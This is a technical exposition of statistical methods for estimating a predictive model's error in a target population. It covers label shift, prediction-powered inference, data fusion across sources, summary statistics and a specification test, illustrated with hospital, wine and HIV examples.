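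Lee and colleagues simulated continuous labels with 500 data points, about half of them from the source, and three inputs. They estimated the mean and variance of the label in the target. The table gives the mean squared error relative to that of an estimator that knows the true weights:

| Method | Mean of the label | Variance of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels weighted by a wrong guess of w | 19.6 | 6.7 |
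| Earlier estimators, same wrong guess | 1.37 to 1.38 | 1.84 to 2.07 |
| New estimators, w estimated in stages | 1.07 to 1.08 | 1.08 to 1.14 |

The new 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 97% of the time. For the mean, the intervals from simple weighting contained it only 22% of the time.

The theory behind these results is less secure for continuous labels than for classes. By one of the lemmas, the integral equation has a stable inverse, which conflicts with the ill-posedness that Liu and Guo describe. With finitely many classes, the equation is an ordinary linear system, so this problem does not arise.

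Lee and colleagues also estimated the average November and December temperature in Szeged, Hungary, from humidity, with January to October as the source. Their estimate was 4.1 degrees, with an interval half a degree wide. The interval is valid only if humidity on 5-degree days has the same mean and spread in March as in November.

### When the target has some labels

Suppose the investigator also learns the diagnoses of 50 target patients. Qiu and colleagues treat label shift as covariate shift with X and Y swapped, so the pooled estimator from the previous section still applies. The target share is now g(y), the probability that a point with label y comes from the target, and the class loss m(y) replaces the conditional loss.

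When there are only a few classes, both functions are small tables, and the estimator reduces to

r̂ = Σ (share of class y among the target labels) × (average loss of all points with label y, from both populations).

When the label is discrete, the investigator needs no regression or classifier. If a class occurs only in the target, the investigator estimates its average loss from the target labels alone. When the label is continuous, g and m are functions of one variable, so they are much easier to learn than functions of ten inputs.

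The variance of the estimator is approximately

(1/n₀) · (E[g(Y) v(Y) | A = 0] + Var(m(Y) | A = 0)),

where v(y) is the variance of the loss within class y. As under covariate shift, source labels reduce only the first term. The second term reflects how many sick people happened to be among the 50, and the source contains no information about how common the disease is in the target.

How much the source helps therefore depends on how different the class losses are. The table gives the standard error of the estimated error rate, in percentage points, when 20% of the target has the disease and the source consists of 500 sick and 500 healthy people:

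| Error rate on sick people | Error rate on healthy people | 50 target labels | 50 target and 1,000 source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1% | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 0% | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In the first row, the model errs at similar rates in both classes, so an imprecise estimate of the class proportions adds little error to the risk estimate, and using the source labels removes 93% of the variance. The model in the last row classifies everyone as healthy, so its error rate equals the prevalence of the disease, and no number of source labels would improve the estimate.

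The model in the second row misses most sick people and rarely raises a false alarm. Even with unlimited source labels, the standard error of its error rate would be 5.0 points, because almost all of the uncertainty is about the prevalence. Unlabelled target inputs would help more than extra source labels. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a separate classifier that flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy people, the investigator can estimate the prevalence about as precisely as with 250 target labels, which would bring the standard error below 3 points.

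## Unlabelled inputs from the target population

Unlabelled target inputs are also useful without label shift, and without any source population, if the investigator can label a few of them. Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 of its patients, and a doctor establishes the outcomes of 50 picked at random. The 50 labelled and 950 unlabelled records then have the same input distribution. The unlabelled records have A = 1, as source records would, so ρ is 5%.

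The plain average of the 50 losses does not use the other 950 records. Those records have no outcomes, but they show what kinds of patients the hospital treats. If 70% of all 1,000 patients are hard cases but only 60% of the labelled ones are, the plain average is probably too low.

### The estimator

The investigator needs a model m̂(x) that predicts the loss from the inputs. The estimator averages its predictions over all n points and adds its mean error on the n₀ labelled ones:

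r̂ = (1/n) Σ m̂(Xᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ [ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − m̂(Xᵢ)]

Suppose m̂ predicts an error rate of 5% for easy cases and 25% for hard ones. The labelled sample has 20 easy and 30 hard cases, and the model under test is wrong on 9 of the 50, or 18%. The average prediction is 17% for the labelled cases and 19% for all 1,000 patients. The model's error rate on the labelled cases is one point higher than predicted, so the estimate for all the patients is 19% + 1% = 20%. This is two points above the plain average of 18% because the labelled sample has a smaller share of hard cases.

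### Why any predictor gives a valid estimate

If m̂ overstated every error rate by 30 points, the first term would rise by 30 points and the second would fall by 30. More generally, if any fixed function h(x) replaces m̂, the first term has expected value E[h(X)] and the second has r − E[h(X)], so their expected sum is r. This requires only that the labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same distribution.

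A predictor with the wrong pattern adds noise but not bias. Suppose h swaps the two groups and predicts 25% for easy cases and 5% for hard ones. It averages 11% over all patients and 13% over the labelled ones, so the estimate is 11% + 5% = 16%. Here h moves the estimate down, which is the wrong direction. It would push the estimate up in a sample with too many hard cases, and these errors cancel over many samples.

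The investigator can learn m̂ from the labelled points with cross-fitting. Qiu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is approximately normal around r in large samples as long as m̂ converges to some fixed function, even a wrong one. If that function is the true conditional loss m, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound, however slowly m̂ converges.

This is a much stronger guarantee than double robustness. It is possible here because the target share g(x) equals ρ for every input, and the investigator can calculate ρ from the counts. The error in ĝ is therefore negligible, and so is its product with the error in m̂.

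If m̂ settles on a function h with mean h̄, the influence function is

D = (1(A = 0)/ρ) · [ℓ(X, Y) − h(X) − (r − h̄)] + h(X) − h̄.

The standard error follows from D in the usual way, and it is correct even when h is not.

### How much the variance falls

For a fixed predictor h, the variance of D gives

Var(r̂) ≈ (1/n₀) · [ρ · Var(ℓ) + (1 − ρ) · Var(ℓ − h)],

with both variances taken in the target population. The plain average has variance Var(ℓ)/n₀, so the predictions help exactly when the errors of h vary less than the losses themselves. The best predictor is h = m, which leaves only the variation that X cannot explain. The fraction of the variance that disappears is then

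(1 − ρ) · Var(m(X)) / Var(ℓ),

or 1 − ρ times the share of the loss variance explained by X. With ρ = 0.1 and 20% explained, the variance falls by 18% and the interval becomes about 9% shorter.

In the example, whether a case is easy or hard explains only 5% of the loss variance, so with 50 labels and 950 unlabelled records the standard error falls from 5.5 points to 5.4. The gain is often this small when the loss is 0 or 1. Using the swapped predictor raises the standard error to 6.0 points.

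The gain is larger when the model's failures are predictable from the inputs. Suppose a model errs on 60% of blurred scans, which make up a fifth of the total, and on 2% of the rest. Blurring then explains 46% of the loss variance, and adding nine unlabelled scans for every labelled one shortens the interval by 23%. With squared error, the inputs explain a large share of the loss variance when the model is far off on some inputs and close on others.

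As with source labels, the gain from adding unlabelled inputs levels off at around ten per label. After that, only a more informative X or a better predictor helps much.

### The two gains add up

Under covariate shift, source labels reduce the part of the variance that X does not explain. Unlabelled inputs reduce the part that X does explain, since they show which inputs the target population contains. The table gives the reduction in interval length when ρ = 0.1, which means nine additional points for each labelled target point. In the covariate shift column, g(x) is the same for every input.

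| Share of loss variance explained by X | Nine unlabelled target inputs per label | Nine source labels per target label, covariate shift only | Nine labelled points per target label, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 47% | 68% |
| 50% | 26% | 26% | 68% |
| 80% | 47% | 9% | 68% |

If both conditions hold, X has the same distribution in the two populations and so does Y given X. The investigator can then treat the source data as target data and average all n losses. The variance falls from σ²/n₀ to σ²/n, a relative reduction of 1 − ρ. The two separate gains also add up to 1 − ρ, because each is 1 − ρ times its share of the variance, and the explained and unexplained shares add up to 1.

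### A simulation with the same five scenarios

Qiu and colleagues tested the estimator in a simulation with the same inputs and sample sizes as their covariate shift simulation. About 10% of the points had labels, and in scenarios A to D these points were chosen purely at random.

| Scenario | Model under test | Noise in the outcome | Variance compared with the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the true regression function | standard deviation 5 | about the same |
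| B | a good linear approximation | standard deviation 1 | about the same |
| C | far from the truth | standard deviation 1 | much smaller |
| D | far from the truth | none | much smaller |

The results are the reverse of those under covariate shift. The formula predicts no reduction in variance in scenario A, where the loss is pure noise, and a 90% reduction in scenario D. The large gains in C and D appeared with samples of 1,000 and 2,000, which contain about 100 and 200 labels. Unlabelled inputs hardly helped in scenario B, where the model is good but imperfect.

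The researchers also ran the estimator with a loss model that was deliberately wrong in the same way as before. The estimates still centred on the true value in all four scenarios, as the theory predicts.

In scenario E, the chance of having a label depended on the inputs, which violates the shared-input condition. The estimator nevertheless appeared consistent. That is weak evidence of robustness, because scenario E used the model from scenario B. When the condition fails, the estimate is off by

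(1 − ρ) · (E[m̂(X) | A = 1] − E[m̂(X) | A = 0]),

and unlabelled inputs barely changed the variance in B, which suggests that the predicted loss varied little from one input to another there. Where predictions do vary, the bias can be large. If half of the 950 unlabelled patients in the easy and hard example were hard cases, instead of 70%, the estimate would centre on 15.2% instead of 19%.

### Prediction-powered inference

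The same estimator is well known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, such as predicted protein structures. They estimate an average outcome and call the correction from the labelled data the rectifier. Replacing the outcome with the loss gives an estimate of risk. Qiu and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference as essentially their estimator with a given, fixed m̂ and no cross-fitting.

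*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the PPI formula to 1976 work on survey sampling, in which researchers had a model's prediction for everyone in a population and true answers for a sample.

Treating the predictor as given helps when labels are scarce, since 50 points are few for training a loss model. The predictor can come from anywhere, as long as it was not trained on the labelled points used for the correction. For example, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses automatic metrics as m̂ and human annotations as the labels.

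A poor predictor can still make the interval wider than the labels alone would, as the swapped one did. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore put a weight λ on the predictions:

r̂ = (average labelled loss) + λ · (average prediction on unlabelled points − average prediction on labelled points)

With λ = 0 this is the plain average, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and the variance is smallest at

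λ = (1 − ρ) · Cov(ℓ, h) / Var(h).

The variance then falls by the fraction (1 − ρ) · corr(ℓ, h)², so it never rises. The squared correlation replaces the share explained by X, and equals it when h = m.

Tuning λ makes even the swapped predictor useful. Its predictions are low exactly where losses are high, so the best λ is −0.95, and the estimate from the example becomes 20%, the same as with the correct predictions.

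Angelopoulos and his coauthors simulated a standard normal outcome and predictions equal to the outcome plus noise, with 10,000 unlabelled points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, untuned predictions don't improve on labels alone, because their errors vary as much as the outcome. Tuning sets λ near 0.5 and halves the variance. With a standard deviation of 2, the untuned interval is about twice as wide as the labels-only interval, while the tuned interval is, by the formula, 11% narrower than the labels-only interval. In the simulation, the tuned intervals were essentially never wider than either alternative.

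### What tuning costs in small samples

Tuning is guaranteed not to hurt only in large samples. In a small one, the investigator has to estimate λ from the same labels that were too few to estimate the risk. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and a very large pool of unlabelled points, tuning lowers the variance only if the absolute correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n₀ − 2), or 0.14 with 50 labels. If the investigator cross-fits λ, estimating it on one half of the labels and applying it to the other, the threshold rises to 1/√(n₀/2 − 2), or 0.21.

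The correlation in the easy and hard example is 0.23, so by this rule 50 labels are barely enough. But tuning with useless predictions raises the variance by only about 2% with 50 labels, or 4% with cross-fitting.

The larger danger is an interval that is too narrow. When the investigator estimates λ from all the labels and then treats it as fixed, the estimated variance is always below that of the plain average, even if the predictions are noise. Mani and colleagues showed the effect with predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals were wider and contained it more often.

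Rare errors are a problem here too. If the model makes no mistakes on the 50 labelled points, the estimated covariance is zero, λ is zero, and the interval is [0, 0], as it is for the plain average. An investigator who needs guaranteed coverage can leave λ at 1 and combine two intervals that are valid for any sample size, such as betting intervals. Adding the endpoints of a 96% interval for the mean residual to those of a 99% interval for the mean prediction gives an interval for the risk with at least 95% coverage.

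### Recall, false positives and AUC

Some measures of a classifier are not simple averages. The true-positive rate, or recall, is a ratio, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to any estimator whose large-sample error is an average of independent terms. The investigator computes the measure from the true labels, from predicted labels on the labelled points, and from predicted labels on all points, then adds a tuned multiple of the difference between the last two results to the first.

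Zou and colleagues simulated 1,000 labelled points and compared five predictors, from the true probability that Y = 1 down to random numbers. A random forest trained on all the inputs did almost as well as the true probability. Random numbers brought no gain for the AUC, but they reduced the variance of the true-positive and false-positive rates because the unlabelled points show how often the classifier's score exceeds the threshold. If the labelled sample contains unusually many high scores, its true-positive rate is probably too high, and the correction lowers it even when the predicted labels are meaningless.

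Zou and colleagues found that the model under test can supply its own predictions in place of missing labels when estimating the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the AUC, but not the mean squared error. If f(X) replaces Y in (Y − f(X))², the predicted loss is zero everywhere, so it carries no information.

For a model that outputs a probability f, predicting the loss directly avoids the problem. The predicted Brier loss, f(1 − f), is a legitimate choice of h when randomly chosen target points are labelled, because those labels correct for errors in the probabilities. Without target labels, using it would be circular, because it assumes the probabilities are right.

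### Unequal chances of being labelled

Investigators often label a larger share of the interesting cases. Suppose the hospital checks 10% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones. Hard cases would make up 92% of the labelled sample, and the sample's expected error rate would be 23.4% instead of 19%. The shared-input estimator would correct this only if its predictions were right, so it is no longer robust to a bad predictor.

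Zou and colleagues restore it by weighting, provided that the chance of being labelled, π(x), depends only on recorded inputs and is never close to 0 or 1. The weight depends on the population of interest:

| Population of interest | Weight of a labelled point | Weight of a prediction in the average over all points |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 1/π(x) | 1 |
| Unlabelled points | (1 − π(x))/π(x) | 1 − π(x) |
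| Labelled points | 1 | π(x) |

When the target is all the hospital's patients, each labelled hard case has weight 10 and each easy one has weight 50. The estimator computes the weighted average loss on the labelled points, then adds a tuned multiple of the difference between the average prediction over all points and the weighted average prediction on the labelled ones. In large samples, its variance is no higher than that of weighting alone. In the last row, the target is the labelled population and the extra inputs come from elsewhere. Those inputs can still reduce the variance if π(x) is known.

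Zou and colleagues tried the method on 6,497 Portuguese wines. The task was to measure how well a wine's density distinguishes red from white. They trained a logistic regression on 2,000 of the wines to predict colour from all the features, and then pretended to know the colour of only some of the others. A wine had a 30% chance of being labelled if its quality score was above 6 and a 20% chance otherwise. These are the estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

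| Measure | Weighted labels only | With predictions | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.214 (0.026) | 0.204 (0.012) | 0.202 (0.012) |
| False-positive rate | 0.097 (0.011) | 0.110 (0.005) | 0.111 (0.005) |
| AUC | 0.790 (0.015) | 0.772 (0.008) | 0.775 (0.007) |

The predictions roughly halved the standard errors, a reduction that would otherwise take about four times as many labels. This is close to the best possible case, because the logistic regression identified the colour almost perfectly (AUC 0.996).

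The guarantee for arbitrary predictors depends on knowing π(x), which was set by design in the wine experiment. If doctors used their own judgment to choose whom to test, the investigator has to estimate π(x), for example with a logistic regression of the correct form. If that form is wrong, a poor predictor biases the final estimate again.

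## Combining several kinds of source data

Unlabelled target inputs and labelled source data reduce different parts of the variance, so an investigator who has both should use both. Suppose a hospital knows the outcomes of 50 randomly chosen patients and holds 5,000 more records without outcomes. Another hospital supplies 6,000 labelled records, and covariate shift is plausible. None of the four linking assumptions describes all of these data, because the unlabelled records share the target's distribution of X and, under covariate shift, the other hospital's records share the target's distribution of Y given X.

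### One condition for many datasets

Qiu and colleagues handle such cases with a condition that Li and Luedtke introduced. The investigator splits each data point Z into K parts and puts them in an order. The distribution of Z is then a product:

P(Z) = P(Z₁) · P(Z₂ | Z₁) · … · P(Z_K | Z₁, …, Z_{K−1})

For each part Z_k, the investigator specifies the set S_k of source populations in which the distribution of Z_k given the earlier parts is the same as in the target. S_k may be empty, and one source may belong to several sets. A source in S_k only has to record Z_k and the parts before it.

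The four linking assumptions are the cases with two parts and one source population:

| Linking assumption | Z₁ | Z₂ | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X | Y | empty | source |
| Label shift | Y | X | empty | source |
| Shared input distribution | X | Y | source | empty |
| Shared label distribution | Y | X | source | empty |

Other problems require splitting the joint distribution into three parts. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, a model diagnoses lung disease from CT scans, classifying the tissue's texture as an intermediate step. Public texture datasets contain images and textures but no diagnoses. With the order image, texture, diagnosis, these datasets can inform only the second part, the distribution of texture given the image. In another example, photographs from the two populations differ in weather but not in objects. The source and target then share the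 distribution of the objects and the distribution of the label given everything else, but not the distribution of the weather given the objects.

### Three datasets, step by step

In the hospital example, Z₁ is X and Z₂ is Y. The 50 labelled target points carry A = 0, the unlabelled records A = 1 and the other hospital's records A = 2, so S₁ = {1} and S₂ = {2}. Let n₀ = 50 and n₁ = 5,000. The estimator is

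r̂ = (1/(n₀ + n₁)) Σ m̂(Xᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ ĝ(Xᵢ) · [ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − m̂(Xᵢ)].

The first sum runs over all 5,050 target inputs, and the second over all 6,050 labelled points. g(x) is the probability that a labelled point with input x comes from the target, so the unlabelled records do not count towards it. The investigator cross-fits as before, splitting all 11,050 points at random into five parts. The labelled points in four of the parts, about 40 from the target and 4,800 from the source, train ĝ and m̂. The investigator then computes the two sums on the fifth part, using its counts in place of n₀ and n₁.

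The datasets enter in different places:

| Dataset | Trains ĝ and m̂ | Average predicted loss | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labelled target points | yes | yes | yes |
| 5,000 unlabelled target inputs | no | yes | no |
| 6,000 labelled source points | yes | no | yes |

The unlabelled records have the same input distribution as the labelled target points, so they can also help to train ĝ, which is otherwise trained on only about 40 target patients. An investigator can train the classifier to distinguish all the target inputs from the source inputs, then divide its odds by 101, the ratio of 5,050 to 50.

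### What the combination gains

The variance of this estimator is approximately

Var(m(X) | A = 0)/(n₀ + n₁) + E[g(X) v(X) | A = 0]/n₀,

where v(x) is the variance of the loss given x. Suppose the loss has a variance of 0.18 in the target and X leaves 80% of it unexplained. The unexplained part is 0.144 and the explained part 0.036. If the source inputs happen to have the same distribution as the target's, g is 50/6,050 for every input, and the standard errors are:

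| Data | Unexplained part | Explained part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 target labels | 0.144/50 | 0.036/50 | 0.060 |
| with 5,000 unlabelled inputs | 0.144/50 | 0.036/5,050 | 0.054 |
| with 6,000 source labels | 0.144/6,050 | 0.036/50 | 0.027 |
| with both | 0.144/6,050 | 0.036/5,050 | 0.006 |

The unlabelled inputs hardly help by themselves, but once the source labels are available, they cut the standard error by a factor of about five. The source labels remove almost all of the unexplained part, leaving mostly uncertainty about which patients the hospital treats. Matching this precision with target labels alone would take about 5,800 labels.

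Source labels reduce the standard error less when the inputs are distributed differently in the source and target populations. Suppose half of the target patients are over 60 but only 1% of the source patients are, and the unexplained variance is the same in both age groups. The investigator then has only 85 labels for older patients, 25 from the target and 60 from the source, and the standard error is 0.021. If the source has no older patients, the standard error is 0.038.

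An estimate this precise is also sensitive to small violations of the covariate shift assumption. If the model's error rate is two percentage points lower on source patients than on similar target patients, the estimate is about two points too low, or more than three standard errors.

Adding the source labels also makes the estimate somewhat less robust, because it is no longer guaranteed to be valid for every m̂, as it is when only unlabelled inputs are used.

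### Why the losses are fitted one after another

With three parts there are two corrections. Suppose Z₁ is a patient's age and symptoms, Z₂ a blood test and Z₃ the diagnosis. One hospital shares the target's distribution of blood tests given age and symptoms, and another shares its distribution of diagnoses given both. The estimator is the sum of three averages:

- the average of m̂₁(Z₁) over the target
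- a weighted average of m̂₂(Z₁, Z₂) − m̂₁(Z₁) over the target and the first hospital
- a weighted average of ℓ − m̂₂(Z₁, Z₂) over the target and the second hospital.

Each correction gets its weights from its own classifier. The investigator fits the loss models in reverse order, first regressing the loss on Z₁ and Z₂ to get m̂₂, then regressing the output of m̂₂ on Z₁ alone to get m̂₁.

Another way to get m̂₁ is to regress the actual loss on Z₁ among the labelled target points. In large samples, this works equally well if every function is estimated accurately enough, but the two methods perform differently when some of the estimates are wrong.

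Suppose half of the target patients are older, and m̂₂ overstates their error rate by 20 points but is right for younger patients. The last correction uses the right weights, but the middle one gives older patients 30% of the total weight instead of 50%.

| | m̂₁ fitted to m̂₂ | m̂₁ fitted to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the average of m̂₁ | +10 points | 0 |
| Average of m̂₂ − m̂₁ | 0 | +6 points |
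| Average of ℓ − m̂₂ | −10 points | −10 points |
| Error in the estimate | 0 | −4 points |

When m̂₁ is fitted to m̂₂, it has the same mistake as m̂₂. The middle correction is then zero in both age groups, so its wrong weights have no effect, and the last correction removes the mistake with the right weights. When m̂₁ is fitted to the actual loss, it is correct but differs from m̂₂, and the middle correction's wrong weights distort that difference.

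Sequential fitting therefore makes the estimator consistent if, at each step, either the classifier is correct or the regression correctly averages the previous regression's output. Over K − 1 steps, this gives 2^(K−1) combinations of correct models that make the estimator consistent, or four in this example. Qiu and colleagues call this property multiple robustness. For a valid confidence interval, the rate condition on the product of the classifier and regression errors must hold at every step.

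### Sources that differ by an unknown tilt

The sequential condition requires some conditional distributions to be identical in the source and the target. *Data fusion using weakly aligned sources* (Li, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this for some sources. A weakly aligned source's distribution may differ from the target's, as long as the ratio between the two has a known form with a few unknown parameters. For each part of the target distribution that the estimate depends on, at least one dataset must still match exactly. In the hospital example, the 50 labelled target points provide that match for Y given X.

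In the simplest case, a tilt, the source's distribution of Y given x is proportional to the target's multiplied by exp(βy). If Y is 0 or 1, the odds of disease are then e^β times as high in the source as in the target for every kind of patient. Covariate shift is the special case β = 0. Other forms allow for a source that records outcomes only above an unknown threshold.

The investigator has to estimate β by comparing the two populations, and having only 50 target labels limits the precision of the estimate. In the hospital example, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.37, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio extends by a factor of about two in each direction.

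The effect of uncertainty about β on the risk estimate depends on the model under test. If the model classifies everyone as healthy, its error rate equals the prevalence, and the uncertainty carries over in full. The standard error of the risk is then 0.054, the same as from the target labels and unlabelled inputs alone. If the model also flags some patients, higher odds of disease add errors among the unflagged patients and remove errors among the flagged ones, so the effects partly cancel. When a quarter of the unexplained variance comes from flagged patients, the standard error is 0.027.

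Li and colleagues prove that weakly aligned sources bring no gain if the tilt can take any form. Any two overlapping distributions are related by some ratio, so assuming that a ratio exists gives no information about the target.

They also simulated estimating the average effect of a treatment from four datasets of 2,000 observations, one of which matched the target exactly. The table compares estimating the tilts with pooling all the data as if every dataset matched the target. Variances are relative to using the matching dataset alone, and coverage is how often the 95% interval contained the true effect.

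| Mismatch | Pooled: variance | Pooled: coverage | Tilts estimated: variance | Tilts estimated: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 96% | 39% | 95% |
| Small | 29% | 88% | 44% | 94% |
| Moderate | 30% | 41% | 44% | 94% |
| Large | 33% | 9% | 46% | 94% |

When there was no mismatch, estimating the tilts raised the variance by half compared with pooling. In these results, the investigator knew the exact form of each tilt. Adding five unnecessary parameters to each tilt raised the variance to between 62% and 90% of the variance from using the matching dataset alone. If the assumed form leaves out something that matters, the estimate is generally biased.

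Li and colleagues applied the method to two trials of an antibody against HIV, one among women in sub-Saharan Africa and the other among men and transgender people in the Americas and Switzerland. They studied how a marker of the antibody's potency varied with the genetics of the virus in 98 participants who had become infected. Because the trials differed in virus subtypes and routes of infection, they used three parameters to let the marker's mean and spread differ between the trials. Adding data from the other trial shortened the confidence intervals by 0.5% to 44% for the African trial and by 13% to 52% for the trial in the Americas and Switzerland.

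### Sources that share different pieces

The sequential condition also requires the parts to be in the same order for every source. Label shift without target labels violates this requirement, because the target supplies the distribution of X, which requires X to come first, while the source supplies the distribution of X given Y, which requires Y to come first. *Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data* (Graham, Carone and Rotnitzky, 2024) extends the theory to sources that each follow their own order.

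One of their examples is a cheap but imperfect disease test. The investigator has test results and patient characteristics from the target population, and an outside study in which patients had both the cheap test and an accurate one. The investigator assumes that the cheap test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations for patients with the same characteristics. The equation for the flag rate under label shift, applied separately to each kind of patient, then gives the prevalence. These data determine the whole joint distribution in the target, and therefore the risk of any model that uses these variables.

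Another example combines a case-control study in the target population with a cohort study elsewhere. A case-control study picks people by diagnosis, so it shows how X is distributed among sick and healthy people but not how common the disease is. If the cohort shares the target's distribution of Y given X, the two studies together determine the prevalence. Suppose 60% of the sick people in the case-control study smoke and 20% of the healthy ones do, and 25% of smokers in the cohort have the disease. Smoking is three times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so the odds of disease among smokers are three times the overall odds. Smokers' odds are 1 to 3, so the overall odds are 1 to 9, a prevalence of 10%.

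The same calculation for non-smokers must give the same prevalence. It does if 5.3% of non-smokers in the cohort have the disease. If 10% of them do, the implied prevalence is 18%, and at least one of the two assumptions is false. Graham and colleagues note that combining such assumptions can restrict what the observed data may look like, even when the investigator assumes nothing else about the target.

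This flexibility requires the investigator to justify a separate assumption for each source. Where a source is assumed to match the target, the theory also requires that no kind of case be vastly more common in one than in the other.

### When only summary statistics are available

Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from sharing individual records, but it may publish a summary such as an average or a regression coefficient. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics*, show how to use it. Let b̃ be the published figure, b̂ the same statistic computed from the target data, and r̂₀ the average of the target losses. Their estimator is

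r̂ = r̂₀ − [Cov(r̂₀, b̂) / (Var(b̂) + Var(b̃))] · (b̂ − b̃).

In the example with easy and hard cases, 60% of the 50 labelled patients are hard cases, and the model errs on 18% of the 50. Suppose a survey of 5,000 of the hospital's patients reports that 70% are hard cases. The model's error rate is 20 points higher on hard cases, so the estimate rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to 20%, the same estimate that the individual unlabelled records gave. If the survey covered only 50 patients, the formula would halve the adjustment, because the survey's 70% would be as uncertain as the investigator's 60%.

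Treating a published figure as exact can be worse than ignoring it. If the survey covered 20 patients, making the full adjustment would give a less precise estimate than the plain average of the losses. The formula avoids this by including the variance of b̃, and Hu and colleagues prove that no regular estimator built from the same information has a smaller large-sample variance. The investigator therefore needs a standard error for the published figure. Without one, the estimate is still consistent, but it may not be more precise than the plain average.

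Combining a source statistic with target labels assumes that the statistic has the same true value in both populations. This is weaker than requiring a whole distribution to match, but it can fail even under covariate shift. In the example, the model's overall error rate is 9% in the source and 19% in the target. If a developer published the source rate, combining it with the target labels would pull the estimate away from the true value. Separate error rates for easy and hard cases would carry over, because under covariate shift they are the same in both populations.

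## Testing the linking assumption with the target labels

An investigator with a few target labels can also use them to check the linking assumption. If the assumption is true, the average of the target losses and the estimate that also uses source data converge to the same risk. A large gap between the two is evidence against the assumption.

### The specification test

Qiu and colleagues turn this idea into a test, following a method that the economist Jerry Hausman published in 1978. Let r̂₀ be the average of the target losses, with standard error SE₀, and let r̂ be the efficient estimate under the assumption, with standard error SE. The test statistic is

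z = (r̂ − r̂₀) / √(SE₀² − SE²).

If the assumption holds and the nuisance functions are estimated accurately enough, z is approximately standard normal in large samples. The test rejects the assumption at the 5% level when z is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

Both estimates use the target labels, so they are not independent, and the variance of the gap r̂₀ − r̂ is not the sum of their variances. Under the assumption, the gap has mean zero. If it were correlated with r̂, adding a small multiple of it to r̂ would give a more precise estimate of the same risk. That is impossible, because r̂ already reaches the efficiency bound. The gap and r̂ must therefore be uncorrelated, so the variance of the gap is SE₀² − SE².

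When the two standard errors are nearly equal, a small error in either changes z a lot, and the estimated difference of the variances can even be negative. Qiu and colleagues mention that the variance of the gap can instead be estimated directly from the difference between the two influence functions.

The test checks whether r̂ converges to the risk, which can happen even when the assumption is false. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose the model errs on 20% of hard cases in the source and 25% in the target, but on 15% of easy cases in the source and 5% in the target. Covariate shift fails in both groups, yet the two biases almost exactly cancel, and the test would reject no more often than if the assumption were true. This does no harm if the investigator wants only this model's risk. For another model the biases may not cancel, so the investigator has to repeat the test for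 each model and each loss.

The test can also reject when the assumption holds, because r̂ can be biased under covariate shift if the estimates of g and m are both poor.

### The South African HIV study

In the HIV exercise, the target population was the peri-urban communities where less than 15% of people who needed antiretroviral treatment received it. Qiu and colleagues grouped every input into categories, used the last recorded value of inputs that changed over time, and treated missing values as a separate category.

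They then estimated the model's error rate in the target population from the 50 target labels alone and under each of the four linking assumptions. The last column gives the p-value of the specification test.

| Assumption | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.060 | 0.12 to 0.36 | |
| Shared input distribution | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 0.29 |
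| Shared label distribution | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Covariate shift | 0.19 | 0.026 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Label shift | 0.23 | 0.059 | 0.11 to 0.34 | 0.42 |

For comparison, the held-back target outcomes gave 0.24, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.26.

The shared label distribution assumption, which implies that infection is equally common in both groups of communities, gives by far the narrowest interval, but it is wrong. Label shift barely changes the standard error. We would expect both results if the model predicted no infection for almost everybody. Its error rate would then be close to the infection rate, and 0.10 would be roughly the infection rate in the source communities.

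The assumption of a shared input distribution passes the test, although it is almost certainly false. One of the inputs is the community's treatment coverage, and the target includes only communities with coverage below 15%, so the assumption could hold only if coverage were also below 15% in all the urban and rural communities.

Assuming covariate shift, which the investigators had judged the most plausible of the four assumptions, cuts the standard error from 0.060 to 0.026. Matching that precision with target labels alone would take about 266 of them. However, the estimate of 0.19 is further from the held-back error rate than the plain average is, and its interval barely extends to 0.24. Qiu and colleagues consider the estimate consistent with the held-back data. Comparing it with the held-back error rate instead of the 50 labels gives a p-value of roughly 0.08, so the estimate may be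 a few points too low, or the investigators may have drawn an unlucky sample.

### How large a bias the test can detect

With these standard errors, the gap has a standard error of √(0.060² − 0.026²) = 0.054. The test rejects at least 80% of the time only if the bias is at least about 2.8 times that, or 0.15. If the true error rate is 24%, the estimate under covariate shift would have to centre on 9% or lower, or on 39% or higher.

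Much smaller biases already ruin the confidence interval:

| Bias of the covariate shift estimate | Chance that the test rejects | Chance that the covariate shift interval contains the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 points | 9% | 79% |
| 5 points | 15% | 51% |
| 10 points | 46% | 3% |
| 15 points | 79% | 0% |

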